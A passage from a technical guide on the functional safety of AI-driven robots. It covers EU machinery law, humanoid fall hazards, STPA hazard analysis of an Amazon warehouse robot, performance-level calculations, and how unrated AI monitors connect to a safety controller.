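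Other requirements cover more than safety functions. If a machine has a self-evolving control system and some degree of autonomy, the system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. For software that performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The rule on task and space governs the manufacturer's design. Although it resembles a permission check, it does not enforce a shift manager's order to close an aisle.

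A second EU law, the AI Act, would have added detailed duties for high-risk AI. These apply to an AI system that is a safety component of a product, if that product requires assessment by a third party. In 2026 the EU changed this arrangement for machinery through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the main effects:

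- Machinery moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply to it directly.
- The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.
- Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the requirements those standards cover.

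*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the omnibus, lists the duties to be transferred: the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The recitals of the omnibus also provide for member states to allow tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before the sector's own rules are complete.

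Trade unions object to the transfer. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, and nobody can later tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation argues that machinery now has no equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated act arrives, and that standards cannot fill a gap in the law.

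There is a gap, but it is narrower than this suggests. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment and recorded data for some learned safety systems. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in products to August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even without the transfer. The confederation's point about the forklift driver is stronger, because the recorded data exist to prove conformity to the authorities, and the Regulation gives a driver or safety representative no right to see them. Nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the AI Act's duties over into the machinery rules.

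### Robots that fall when they lose power

A humanoid can fall when it loses power, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. This undermines the assumption behind most machine safety that a robot without power is harmless. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, and a safety engineer quoted there warned that one could crush someone if it fell after losing power.

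ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 to address this hazard. The standard will cover "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, which fall without active balancing, including robots on two or four legs and self-balancing wheeled machines. A robot with a humanoid upper body on a wide, stable base would presumably not be covered. The working group did not base the scope on the word "humanoid" because the industry could not agree how many arms or legs a humanoid has or whether it may have wheels.

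Franklin told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which means publication in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and they had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. She called the pace fast for a standard. Later in 2026, Mint reported that the panel still expected to publish by mid-2028. Publication dates for standards often slip, so a company that plans to deliver robots in 2028 should not depend on this date.

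Until then, a factory that wants a humanoid has to combine a risk assessment under ISO 12100 with the functional safety standards. ISO 10218-1 may help with the arms, because its scope excludes only the mobility of a robot on a mobile platform, but that exclusion includes falls. The simplest protection is to keep people out of reach. Robots from the American company Agility already work this way at an auto-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage.

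ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots, so it will not cover robots in homes. The group writing it is setting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13482. A household humanoid would need a service robot standard such as ISO 13482, but the 2014 edition of that standard predates the current generation of robots controlled by learned models.

China has moved faster, but its framework only sets out which standards to write, so a robot cannot be tested against it. In February 2026 a committee under the industry ministry released the framework, which covers humanoids and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes its six parts, including complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

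The first six national standards followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, covering general principles, perception, planning, motion control and manipulation. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing. At least the parts on motion control and manipulation are recommended, not mandatory, according to *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界.

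Most of the published figures measure competence. A standards manager at the institute that led the drafting of the motion control part explained them to Beijing Daily (北京日报) in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot should update the measured state of its body at least 200 times a second and calculate whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. With one arm, it should grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. These figures help compare products, but a grasping score does not indicate how often a safety function will fail.

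One figure, a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, does concern safety. It limits the force of a walking collision but does little to limit the force of a fall. A 90-kilogram robot walking at this speed has about 11 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 700 joules, more than sixty times as much. None of the six standards is specifically about functional safety, so a manufacturer that follows them all still needs a separate safety case.

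### Whether existing standards are enough

Some engineers think the existing functional safety standards already set the right demands. David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot arm maker Universal Robots, argues this for humanoids in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*. He says ISO 13849-1 sets clear requirements, up to PL e in some environments, and that meeting them takes redundancy, fault tolerance and certified components. His company sells conventional arms and would benefit commercially from strict treatment of humanoids, but his argument does not depend on that. If a robot can injure someone by falling, its balance control may have to meet the same reliability standard as any other safety function, however difficult that is.

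The opposing view is that these standards assume someone can specify the robot's behaviour in advance. The scope of ISO 10218-1 supports this view, since it covers hazards from the robot's intended use and from specified, reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can list the uses of a welding robot that repeats a fixed program, but not those of a robot that follows any spoken instruction. Alt and colleagues' example of the knife and the toddler supports a related criticism. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology, although most of the studies dealt with physical safety and relatively few with standards.

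The disagreement is smaller for some robots than for others. Existing standards are adequate against collisions for a wheeled robot in a closed warehouse, because "stop before reaching a person" is a complete specification whatever the AI model does, and a scanner with a safety controller can meet it. The standards help much less when safety depends on recognising an object or understanding a task, because no established method can show that a learned model does this reliably enough. For a robot that cannot safely lose power, the standards specify how reliable a protective function must be, but engineers still have to find a function that protects the people beside it.

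## Deriving safety functions and their required reliability

Before choosing a scanner or a safety controller, a builder has to know which safety functions the robot needs and how reliable each one must be. A hazard analysis identifies the functions, such as sending a stop command when a person is within braking distance. A risk estimate then sets the required PL or SIL for each function. For driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4 specifies some of the functions and their required reliability. A builder who adds a learned model still has to work out how the model could cause a dangerous command or prevent a necessary one.

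### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that could be dangerous, and then for everything that could cause them, including but not limited to broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst case. Each hazard, turned around, becomes a safety constraint. "The robot comes too close to a person" becomes "the robot must keep a minimum distance from people".
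2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. On a warehouse robot, commands pass from the operator through the planner and motion controller to the wheels, and sensor data return.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The analysts must also state the context. "Resume driving" is harmless in an empty aisle and dangerous when someone is standing in front of the robot.
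4. **Identify loss scenarios.** These explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The controller may have failed, its logic may be wrong, or it may respond too slowly. Its process model, the internal record of the machine and its surroundings, may not match reality. A correct command may also get lost on its way to the motors.

The analysts then write requirements that prevent the unsafe control actions or limit their effects. They record which loss, hazard and scenario each requirement addresses, so that someone who later changes the model or the warehouse can see which requirements to recheck.

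Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. The list of scenarios may be incomplete, because it depends on how well the analysts know the system. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) later proposed a more formal procedure for building scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

### What component failure analysis misses

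Older methods focus on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider how each component could fail and what would happen next. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit faults such as a stuck relay or a broken cable, but they are much weaker for injuries that occur even though every part meets its specification.

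Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown but also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

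A 2018 warehouse accident in New Jersey followed the same pattern, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. A robot punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for the load it was carrying. STPA would have found this hazard only if the analysts had considered harm from the load as well as from the robot.

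Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on it, so the claim would be stronger with independent support. Companies can also combine STPA with older methods, as the robotaxi developer Zoox (2026) does with FMEA. This makes sense because engineers still need component analysis to calculate how often hardware will fail dangerously, which STPA does not do.

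### Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

At an MIT workshop in March 2026, Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented an STPA of an AI-driven warehouse robot. Negri (2026) describes the work as a proposed framework, still in development, in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*.

The robot carries goods between storage and picking stations at up to 2.0 metres per second, day and night, among people. A neural network combines data from a laser scanner and a depth camera. In the baseline design, the safety logic can only let the robot continue or trigger an emergency stop. The design cannot detect inputs unlike the network's training data, and the operator receives only periodic logs.

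Negri lists three losses: injury or death of a worker, damage to the warehouse or its equipment, and downtime. The hazards that can lead to them are a robot too close to a person, a robot moving fast near people, and a robot that is in a restricted zone or unable to move. The constraints include speed limits of 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre.

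From these, Negri derives nine unsafe control actions:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Motion controller | Does not send a stop command | A person is within braking distance, but the AI's picture of the scene has a gap or the input is unfamiliar |
| Motion controller | Sends the stop command too late | A person is within braking distance, and the AI takes 150 milliseconds because the fleet is overloaded |
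| Motion controller | Applies the stop command too long | Nobody is there, but the AI has misclassified an object |
| Motion controller | Resumes driving too soon | A person is still 0.8 metres away, but the AI's confidence has recovered |
| Motion controller | Does not reduce speed | A person is within 2 metres, but the controller has no rule linking speed to distance |
| Motion controller | Reduces speed incorrectly | A person is within 2 metres, and the robot slows only to 1.5 metres per second |
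| Path planner | Does not reroute | An out-of-date map leads the robot into a restricted zone |
| AI perception | Updates its picture of the scene too late | The robot's estimate of its own position is wrong by more than 0.2 metres |
| AI perception | Supplies a wrong picture of the scene | The input is unfamiliar, and the AI misclassifies objects with high confidence |

Negri argues that a traditional FMEA would hardly capture the two perception entries, because the software can be running normally in both.

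Nine causal scenarios describe how these actions might arise, and most involve no sudden component failure. In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as someone walks into the blind spot. In another, workers wear yellow vests, which the training data did not adequately represent. New lighting lowers the AI's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and nothing in the baseline detects the change. A crowded scene with 15 people and eight robots raises the total delay to 116 milliseconds, although every component stays within its specification.

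### From a growing fleet to a stop-time requirement

One chain in Negri's analysis starts with a business decision to add more robots.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | A robot injures or kills a worker |
| Hazard | The robot touches a worker or comes too close |
| Constraint | The robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance |
| Unsafe control action | The motion controller sends the stop command too late |
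| Causal scenario | Fifty robots operate in a system designed for 20, and latency rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
| Requirement | The motion controller must send the stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance, at the 95th percentile |

At 2.0 metres per second, a robot travels about 4 centimetres in 22 milliseconds and 36 centimetres in 180 milliseconds. If its designers calculated the braking distance with a 22-millisecond delay but the actual delay was 180 milliseconds, the robot would stop about 32 centimetres further on than they expected. An FMEA of the robot could easily miss this, because the scanner, computer and brakes all work.

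At the 95th percentile, 95 out of 100 stop commands must meet the 100-millisecond limit. Negri allows the rest up to 150 milliseconds, so the scenario's 180-millisecond delay would fail the requirement if the clock covered all of it. However, the clock starts when the robot detects the person. If the AI needs the extra time to produce that detection, the motion controller could meet its limit and the robot would still stop too late. To include detection time, the limit would have to run from the moment the person enters the sensor's view.

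Some of the inputs also need checking. The scenario assumes a design for 20 robots, but Negri's operating limits allow 40 in each zone. Negri also does not explain why more robots would slow down the safety computing, which the robot does on board. Capping the number of robots in a zone would address the cause directly, but none of the eight requirements enforces a cap.

### The eight requirements and the proposed supervisor

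| Requirement | Acceptance criterion | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop promptly after detecting a person | 95% of commands within 100 milliseconds, all within 150 | Test with real control hardware and simulated surroundings |
| Detect hazards | At least 98% coverage over 50,000 scenarios | Simulation |
| Slow to 0.5 metres per second when inputs are unfamiliar or performance degrades | Within 2 seconds for every injected fault | Fault injection |
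| Keep detecting people if one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios | Simulated sensor failures |
| Intervene effectively without creating new hazards | At least 95% effective, with new hazards in under 2% | Analysis after interventions |
| Deliver safety commands reliably | All delivered within 50 milliseconds, with up to three repeats | Communication stress test |
| Track the robot's position | 99% of errors below 0.2 metres | Comparison with true position |
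| Show safety indicators to the operator in real time | Investigation within 24 hours if one worsens by more than 5% | Audit of logs |

According to Negri, the baseline robot already meets the requirements on stopping time and hazard detection. For the other six requirements, Negri proposes a Runtime Safety Supervisor between the operator and the navigation software. Its monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate upcoming risks. A decision engine then changes the robot's operating mode, reduces its speed or triggers an emergency stop. The supervisor also requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command, so that it can detect lost commands.

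Some of the targets look provisional. A robot at full speed has 2 seconds to slow down and can travel up to 4 metres in that time, but it should already be at half speed when a person is 2 metres away. The detection target is also stricter with a failed sensor (99%) than with all sensors working (98%), and Negri doesn't explain why.

Negri concludes that the new design satisfies all eight requirements. Because the analysis, architecture and simulations are still in progress, this can only mean that some part of the design addresses each requirement. The validation plan starts with more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, followed by a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month field trial with 120. Amazon has not yet scheduled the pilot or the field trial, so there is no evidence from working warehouses that the supervisor meets the requirements.

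Negri also does not assign a PL or SIL to any of the eight requirements. STPA, by design, does not produce these ratings. Leveson and Thomas describe its safety requirements as functional, not probabilistic, and doubt that anyone can verify a failure probability for a system that depends heavily on software. The machinery standards still require a figure for hardware failures, so a builder who has used STPA needs another method to set it.

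### From risk to a required performance level

ISO 13849-1 uses a risk graph, which combines three judgements about the hazard. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explain how to make them:

- **Severity** is slight if the injury would normally heal, and serious if it would be permanent or fatal.
- **Exposure** is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
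- **Avoidability** depends on whether a person could realistically notice the danger and get out of the way. A slow machine with free space around it helps. The designer may not count on the control system to limit the danger, because the control system could be what has failed.

| Severity and exposure | Person can avoid the harm | Person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | PL a | PL b |
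| Slight injury, frequent exposure | PL b | PL c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | PL c | PL d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | PL d | PL e |

The designer makes these judgements as if the safety function did not exist. For example, a guillotine for stacks of paper needs PL e, because operators reach under the blade in every cycle and it drops too fast for them to pull back.

A heavy warehouse robot could fatally injure the pickers who work around it all day. The risk graph gives PL d if they can step aside in time and PL e if they can't, for example because the robot moves fast in a narrow aisle. If the product standard already specifies a level for the function, the builder uses that level instead.

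The designer may lower the result by one level if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines shows that a hazardous event is unlikely. This would be hard to justify for a robot with a new learned model, because the model has no accident history and an update could change its behaviour.

Under IEC 62061, the designer adds scores for frequency, the probability of a hazardous event and avoidance to get a class, then looks up the SIL for that class and the severity of the injury. In an example from *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the scores are 4, 3 and 5, which give class 12.

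### What the levels mean in failures per hour

Each PL corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts the upper limit of each range into years of continuous operation.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Average time between dangerous failures, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
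| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

PL b also corresponds to SIL 1, and PL a has no matching SIL. Hauke and colleagues explain the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The later edition (ISO, 2023) has a separate clause on how PLs and SILs correspond.

A PL requires a low failure rate, but that rate covers only random hardware faults, such as a transistor that burns out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or software, and they affect every robot built the same way. For example, if someone sets a scanner's protective zone too short, the scanner can fail to protect people even when its hardware works perfectly. The standard therefore also requires measures against such mistakes, and analyses like STPA can help to find them.

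Engineers calculate these rates from component data, the use of redundant channels and the effectiveness of self-tests, because measuring them would take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour would require about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Amazon's planned field trial would provide only about 530,000 robot-hours even if all 120 robots ran nonstop for six months.

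The rates apply to a single robot, so the expected number of failures grows with the fleet. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 6,000 hours a year each, and the stop function on each robot fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the range for PL d. The expected number of dangerous failures per year is

1,000 × 6,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 3

This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that the robots fail independently. Each of the three predicted failures is one robot losing its stop function, which injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault and neither they nor the robot avoids the collision. The company should still expect such failures and plan to find them quickly. The risk graph has no input for the number of robots, so the operator of a very large fleet may have good reason to choose a higher level than the graph gives.

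### Why 98% detection is not enough

Negri's target of 98% hazard detection may look demanding, but over 50,000 test scenarios it allows 1,000 misses. A percentage per scenario is also a different measure from a failure rate per hour, so comparing them requires an assumption about how often the robot meets people. If a robot has ten encounters an hour in which it must react to a person, a detector that misses 2% of them will miss

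10 × 0.02 = 0.2 people per hour

That is one miss every five hours, or 200,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The fleet of 1,000 robots would have 1.2 million misses a year, compared with three dangerous failures of the stop function.

The figure of ten encounters is illustrative and doesn't come from Amazon. The calculation also assumes that the detector performs as well in the warehouse as in the tests, and that after missing a person it doesn't recognise them in time for the robot to stop. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the camera delivers 30 images a second and the detector may recognise the person in a later one. But if the detector fails to recognise people in yellow vests, it may miss the same person in every image. Even if only one miss in a thousand lasted too long for the robot to stop in time, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, still 200 times the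 limit.

A miss of this kind has the same result for the person in the aisle as a random hardware failure, because the robot doesn't stop. But it doesn't count as a random hardware failure, because the detector is working as its developers built it, so a builder cannot convert 98% coverage into a PL.

IEC 61508 allows designers to rate a safety function by its probability of failure each time it is needed, but only if it is needed no more than once a year. A robot in a busy warehouse has to detect people far more often than that, so the hourly limit applies. At ten encounters an hour, a detector that performed the function alone would have to miss fewer than one person in 10 million to stay below the PL d limit. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million representative encounters without a miss.

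A learned detector with 98% coverage therefore cannot provide the stop function alone. It could still slow the robot early in most encounters, so that the safety-rated scanner rarely has to stop it.

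## Building the safety controller and separating it from the AI computer

The required PL applies to the whole stop function, so a builder has to design the path from sensor to motor as one system. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, divides such a path into an input device, a logic controller and an output device. On the warehouse robot, these are the laser scanner, the safety controller and the part of the motor drive that removes torque.

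### From the scanner to the motor

When a worker steps out from behind a rack, the stop function works in three steps:

1. The scanner measures a distance that falls inside its protective zone. It confirms this over a few sweeps, so that a speck of dust doesn't halt the robot, and then switches off two output signals.
2. The safety controller reads both signals. If either is off, it switches off its own two signals to the drive.
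3. The drive blocks the pulses that control the current in the motor windings. The motor can then produce no torque, whatever speed the motion controller requests.

All these signals stay on while the floor is clear, so a cut cable or a failed scanner has the same effect as a person in the zone. If the scanner sent a signal only when it detected someone, a cut cable would look like an empty aisle. A moving robot may also need brakes, depending on the type of stop its builder chooses.

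The builder specifies the safety function before choosing the hardware. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the specification must include the required PL, the event that triggers the function, the longest permitted response time, what happens when power fails, and the conditions for a restart. It must also describe every interface with the ordinary control system. On an AI-driven robot, the AI computer could interfere with the safety function through these interfaces.

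### Redundant channels and self-tests

A channel is a set of parts that can perform the safety function by itself. If a relay sticks in one of two channels, the other can still stop the robot. But someone has to find the stuck relay, or the robot will keep running with only one working channel until that one fails too.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) measures how well self-tests find such faults. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) gives the formula from ISO 13849-1:

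DC = *λ*DD / *λ*D

Here *λ*D is the rate of all dangerous failures and *λ*DD is the rate of those that the tests can detect. If a part has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and a DC of 90%, its undetected dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Coverage from 60% to 90% counts as low, from 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

A safety controller can test an output by switching it off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the drive to react, and checking that the voltage drops. Without these pulses, a fault may show up only when the robot next has to stop. DGUV notes that the diagnostic coverage a designer may claim can then be limited by how often the robot stops, since each stop acts as a test. For example, a designer may be able to claim 99% coverage if the test happens at least once a month, but none if it happens less than once a year.

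Redundancy also fails if one cause disables both channels, such as a voltage surge or water in a shared connector. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a daily test finds any failed channel. Both will fail independently on the same day at a rate of about

(10⁻⁶)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, these failures add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 800 times as much. Separate cable routes, overvoltage protection and different technologies in the two channels reduce this share. ISO 13849-1 provides a checklist of such measures, and DGUV says designers must document their assessment.

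Learned detectors are particularly prone to common-cause failure. Running the same network on two computers protects against a burnt-out chip in one of them, but if the training data contained too few workers in yellow vests, both copies will miss the same worker.

### The architecture categories

ISO 13849-1 groups these choices into five categories. The last column shows the highest level each category can reach, according to Lundteigen's table, if its parts are reliable enough.

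| Category | Structure | Effect of one fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The function may be lost | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The function may be lost, but this is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | The function may be lost until a test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Two channels that monitor each other | The function still works, but undetected faults may accumulate | d |
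| 4 | Two channels with high diagnostic coverage | The function still works, even if undetected faults accumulate | e |

The table is a guide for a first design. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the standard dropped the previous edition's simplified table and kept the more detailed bar chart. The new edition also assigns a category to each subsystem, so one path may combine a Category 3 scanner with a Category 4 safety controller.

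An edge computer cannot be a Category 1 device because complex components do not count as well-tried. Category 2 is difficult because its tests must run either at least 100 times as often as people trigger the safety function or at each demand, in time to prevent the harm. Under the first option, a robot that has to react to people ten times an hour would need a test every 3.6 seconds.

Small differences in diagnostic coverage can change the result. Lundteigen gives the example of a saw that needs PL d, with a door switch that cuts the motor's power through a contactor (a heavy-duty relay). The average time to a dangerous failure is 52 years and the average diagnostic coverage is 73.6%. Medium coverage starts at 90% in the same text, so this coverage is low, and the text's table gives a Category 2 design with low coverage only PL c. The saw would need better self-tests or a second channel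 to reach PL d, but Lundteigen calls the coverage medium and accepts a Category 2 design.

### Adding up the failure rates

Manufacturers of safety-rated parts usually publish a dangerous failure rate for each one. DGUV describes adding these rates as the preferred method for a complete function. If a failure of any part disables the function, the calculation for the warehouse robot might be:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour | PL band of this figure |
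|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Safety controller | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Drive | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Whole function | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

PL e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷, so three parts in the PL e band produce a function in the PL d band. This is enough if the robot needs PL d, but not if it needs PL e.

The scanner contributes 73% of the total, so a better scanner would lower the total most. Halving the drive's rate would bring the total to exactly 10⁻⁷, which is still not below the limit. If a manufacturer publishes no rate for a part, the builder has to calculate one. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides Markov models for this, which represent how a system moves between working and failed states.

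A low enough rate does not by itself earn a PL. Several other conditions apply:

- Each part must have a suitable structure, diagnostic coverage and protection against common-cause failures. A scanner can have a rate in the PL e band and still carry only a PL d rating, and that limits the whole function to PL d.
- The builder needs a functional safety plan to prevent mistakes in specification, design and later changes.
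- The software must follow the standard's development process. DGUV points out that this part of the standard has no specific requirements for AI software.
- The hardware must withstand the conditions of use, including electromagnetic interference.
- A subsystem cannot reach PL e solely because its designer has argued that certain faults will never occur.
- The builder must validate the finished function by analysis and at least a functional test.

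### Four places for a check

A builder can put a check in a remote service, on the robot's edge computer, in the motion controller, or in the safety controller and drive. The times below are typical, not guaranteed, except where noted in the table.

| Place | What it can observe | How fast it acts | What bypasses it | Can it be safety-rated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API | Orders, users, site rules, the whole fleet | Tenths of a second, or not at all if the network fails | Any command issued on the robot, and any motion already under way | Not as an ordinary web service |
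| Robot's edge computer | Camera images, maps, the AI model's outputs and internal signals | About 50 milliseconds, longer under load | Another program or network route to the motion controller | Only with hardware and software designed for it |
| Motion controller | Planned path, joint positions, speeds, motor currents | 5–20 milliseconds | A maintenance port on the drive, or a fault in the controller itself | Sometimes, but most have no rating |
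| Safety controller and drive | Distances and speeds from rated sensors | Within a fixed maximum, often more than 100 milliseconds with a scanner | Altered settings, a disabled protective zone, hazards its sensors cannot detect | Yes |

The motion controller often reacts sooner than the safety controller, because a scanner needs several sweeps to confirm that someone is there. But the safety controller has a known maximum delay and a known failure rate. QNX, which sells operating systems for such machines, similarly distinguishes fast systems from predictable ones.

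The stopping distance depends on the longest time a safety check can take. Suppose a check on the edge computer usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 500. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would usually travel 6 centimetres before it reacts, but occasionally 60 centimetres. The builder has to allow for 60 centimetres or rely on a different check.

Each check belongs where the information it needs is available. The safety controller can still stop the robot if the other three all let a bad command through. Only the rated check counts towards the required PL, but enforcing the same limit in several places often makes sense because the robot works more smoothly if the planner already slows it down near people.

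### Connecting an unrated monitor

An AI monitor on the edge computer may notice problems that the safety controller cannot, such as a dirty lens or a person reaching towards the robot from outside the scanner's zone. The builder can use its warnings without giving it a safety rating, provided that it can only restrict the robot further. For a speed limit, the safety controller applies

*v*max = min(*v*safety, *v*monitor)

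where *v*safety is the limit based on rated sensors and *v*monitor is the limit the AI monitor requests. Whatever number the monitor sends, *v*max never exceeds *v*safety.

Suppose the robot follows the speed limits in Negri's analysis and the scanner measures someone 1.5 metres away, so *v*safety is 1.0 metre per second. If new lamps make the camera images unfamiliar and the monitor requests 0.5 metres per second, the robot slows to 0.5. When the monitor recovers and allows 2.0, the robot speeds up only to 1.0, because *v*safety still applies.

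The monitor might also crash just after it has allowed full speed. It therefore sends a heartbeat, a number that increases with each message, for instance every 100 milliseconds. If no new number arrives for 300 milliseconds, the safety controller sets *v*monitor to a low speed or zero. The monitor should increase the number only after it finishes checking a fresh image, because a heartbeat produced by a separate program may continue after the check has frozen.

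Three more conditions keep the connection from weakening the rated path:

- The stop function must meet its required PL with the monitor disconnected.
- The connection must have no command that resets a stop, shrinks a protective zone or switches off a sensor.
- Electrical faults or floods of messages from the AI computer must not damage or delay the safety controller. It can read one message of fixed length per cycle, for example, and ignore the rest. Lundteigen notes that ISO 13849-1 requires proof that ordinary functions cannot block or delay safety functions, even when they are faulty.

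Unnecessary slowdowns are safe, but if the monitor slows every robot fifty times a day, staff will be tempted to disconnect it. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise people's motivation to defeat safety functions, and it makes sense to do the same for an unrated monitor.

Some monitors relax a limit, for example by reporting that an area is empty so that the robot can drive faster. A wrong report then removes the protection that the limit provided. The whole chain that produces the report, including any learned detector, is therefore part of the safety function and needs a matching safety rating.

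### Safe communication

Signals between the scanner, the safety controller and the drive often travel over a network instead of separate wires. The network doesn't need a safety rating if the devices at each end detect every relevant kind of transmission error. FSoE, PROFIsafe and CIP Safety are established protocols that work this way.

| Error | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| A message gets lost or arrives late | A timeout expires before the next valid message |
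| A message repeats or arrives out of order | The sequence number is wrong |
| Interference changes the contents | The checksum does not match |
| A message comes from the wrong device | The sender's identifier is wrong |

In each case, the receiver must move to a safe state if the problem lasts longer than a set timeout. The timeout adds to the robot's reaction time, so a timeout of 50 milliseconds adds 6 centimetres to the stopping distance of a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second.

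A checksum is a number calculated from the contents of a message, and a corrupted message can match its checksum by chance. Suppose a device sends 100 messages a second and interference corrupts one in a million, which makes 0.36 corrupted messages an hour. A 16-bit checksum misses roughly one in 65,536 random corruptions, or

0.36 / 65,536 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is more than five times the upper limit for PL d. With 32 bits, the rate falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, a negligible addition to the robot's total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Some missed corruptions would be harmless, but a designer can seldom prove that most are.

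Wireless links need the same timeout. According to Lundteigen, a basic requirement of European machinery law is that a machine under wireless control must stop automatically if it no longer receives the correct signal.

None of these measures stops a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can write a message can also calculate its checksum and sequence number. Protection against forged messages requires cryptographic authentication.

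### Protecting the safety settings

The size of the protective zone, the speed limits and the timeouts are settings stored in the scanner, the drive or the safety controller. European machinery law, as Lundteigen summarises it, forbids uncontrolled changes to a machine's settings if they could lead to danger.

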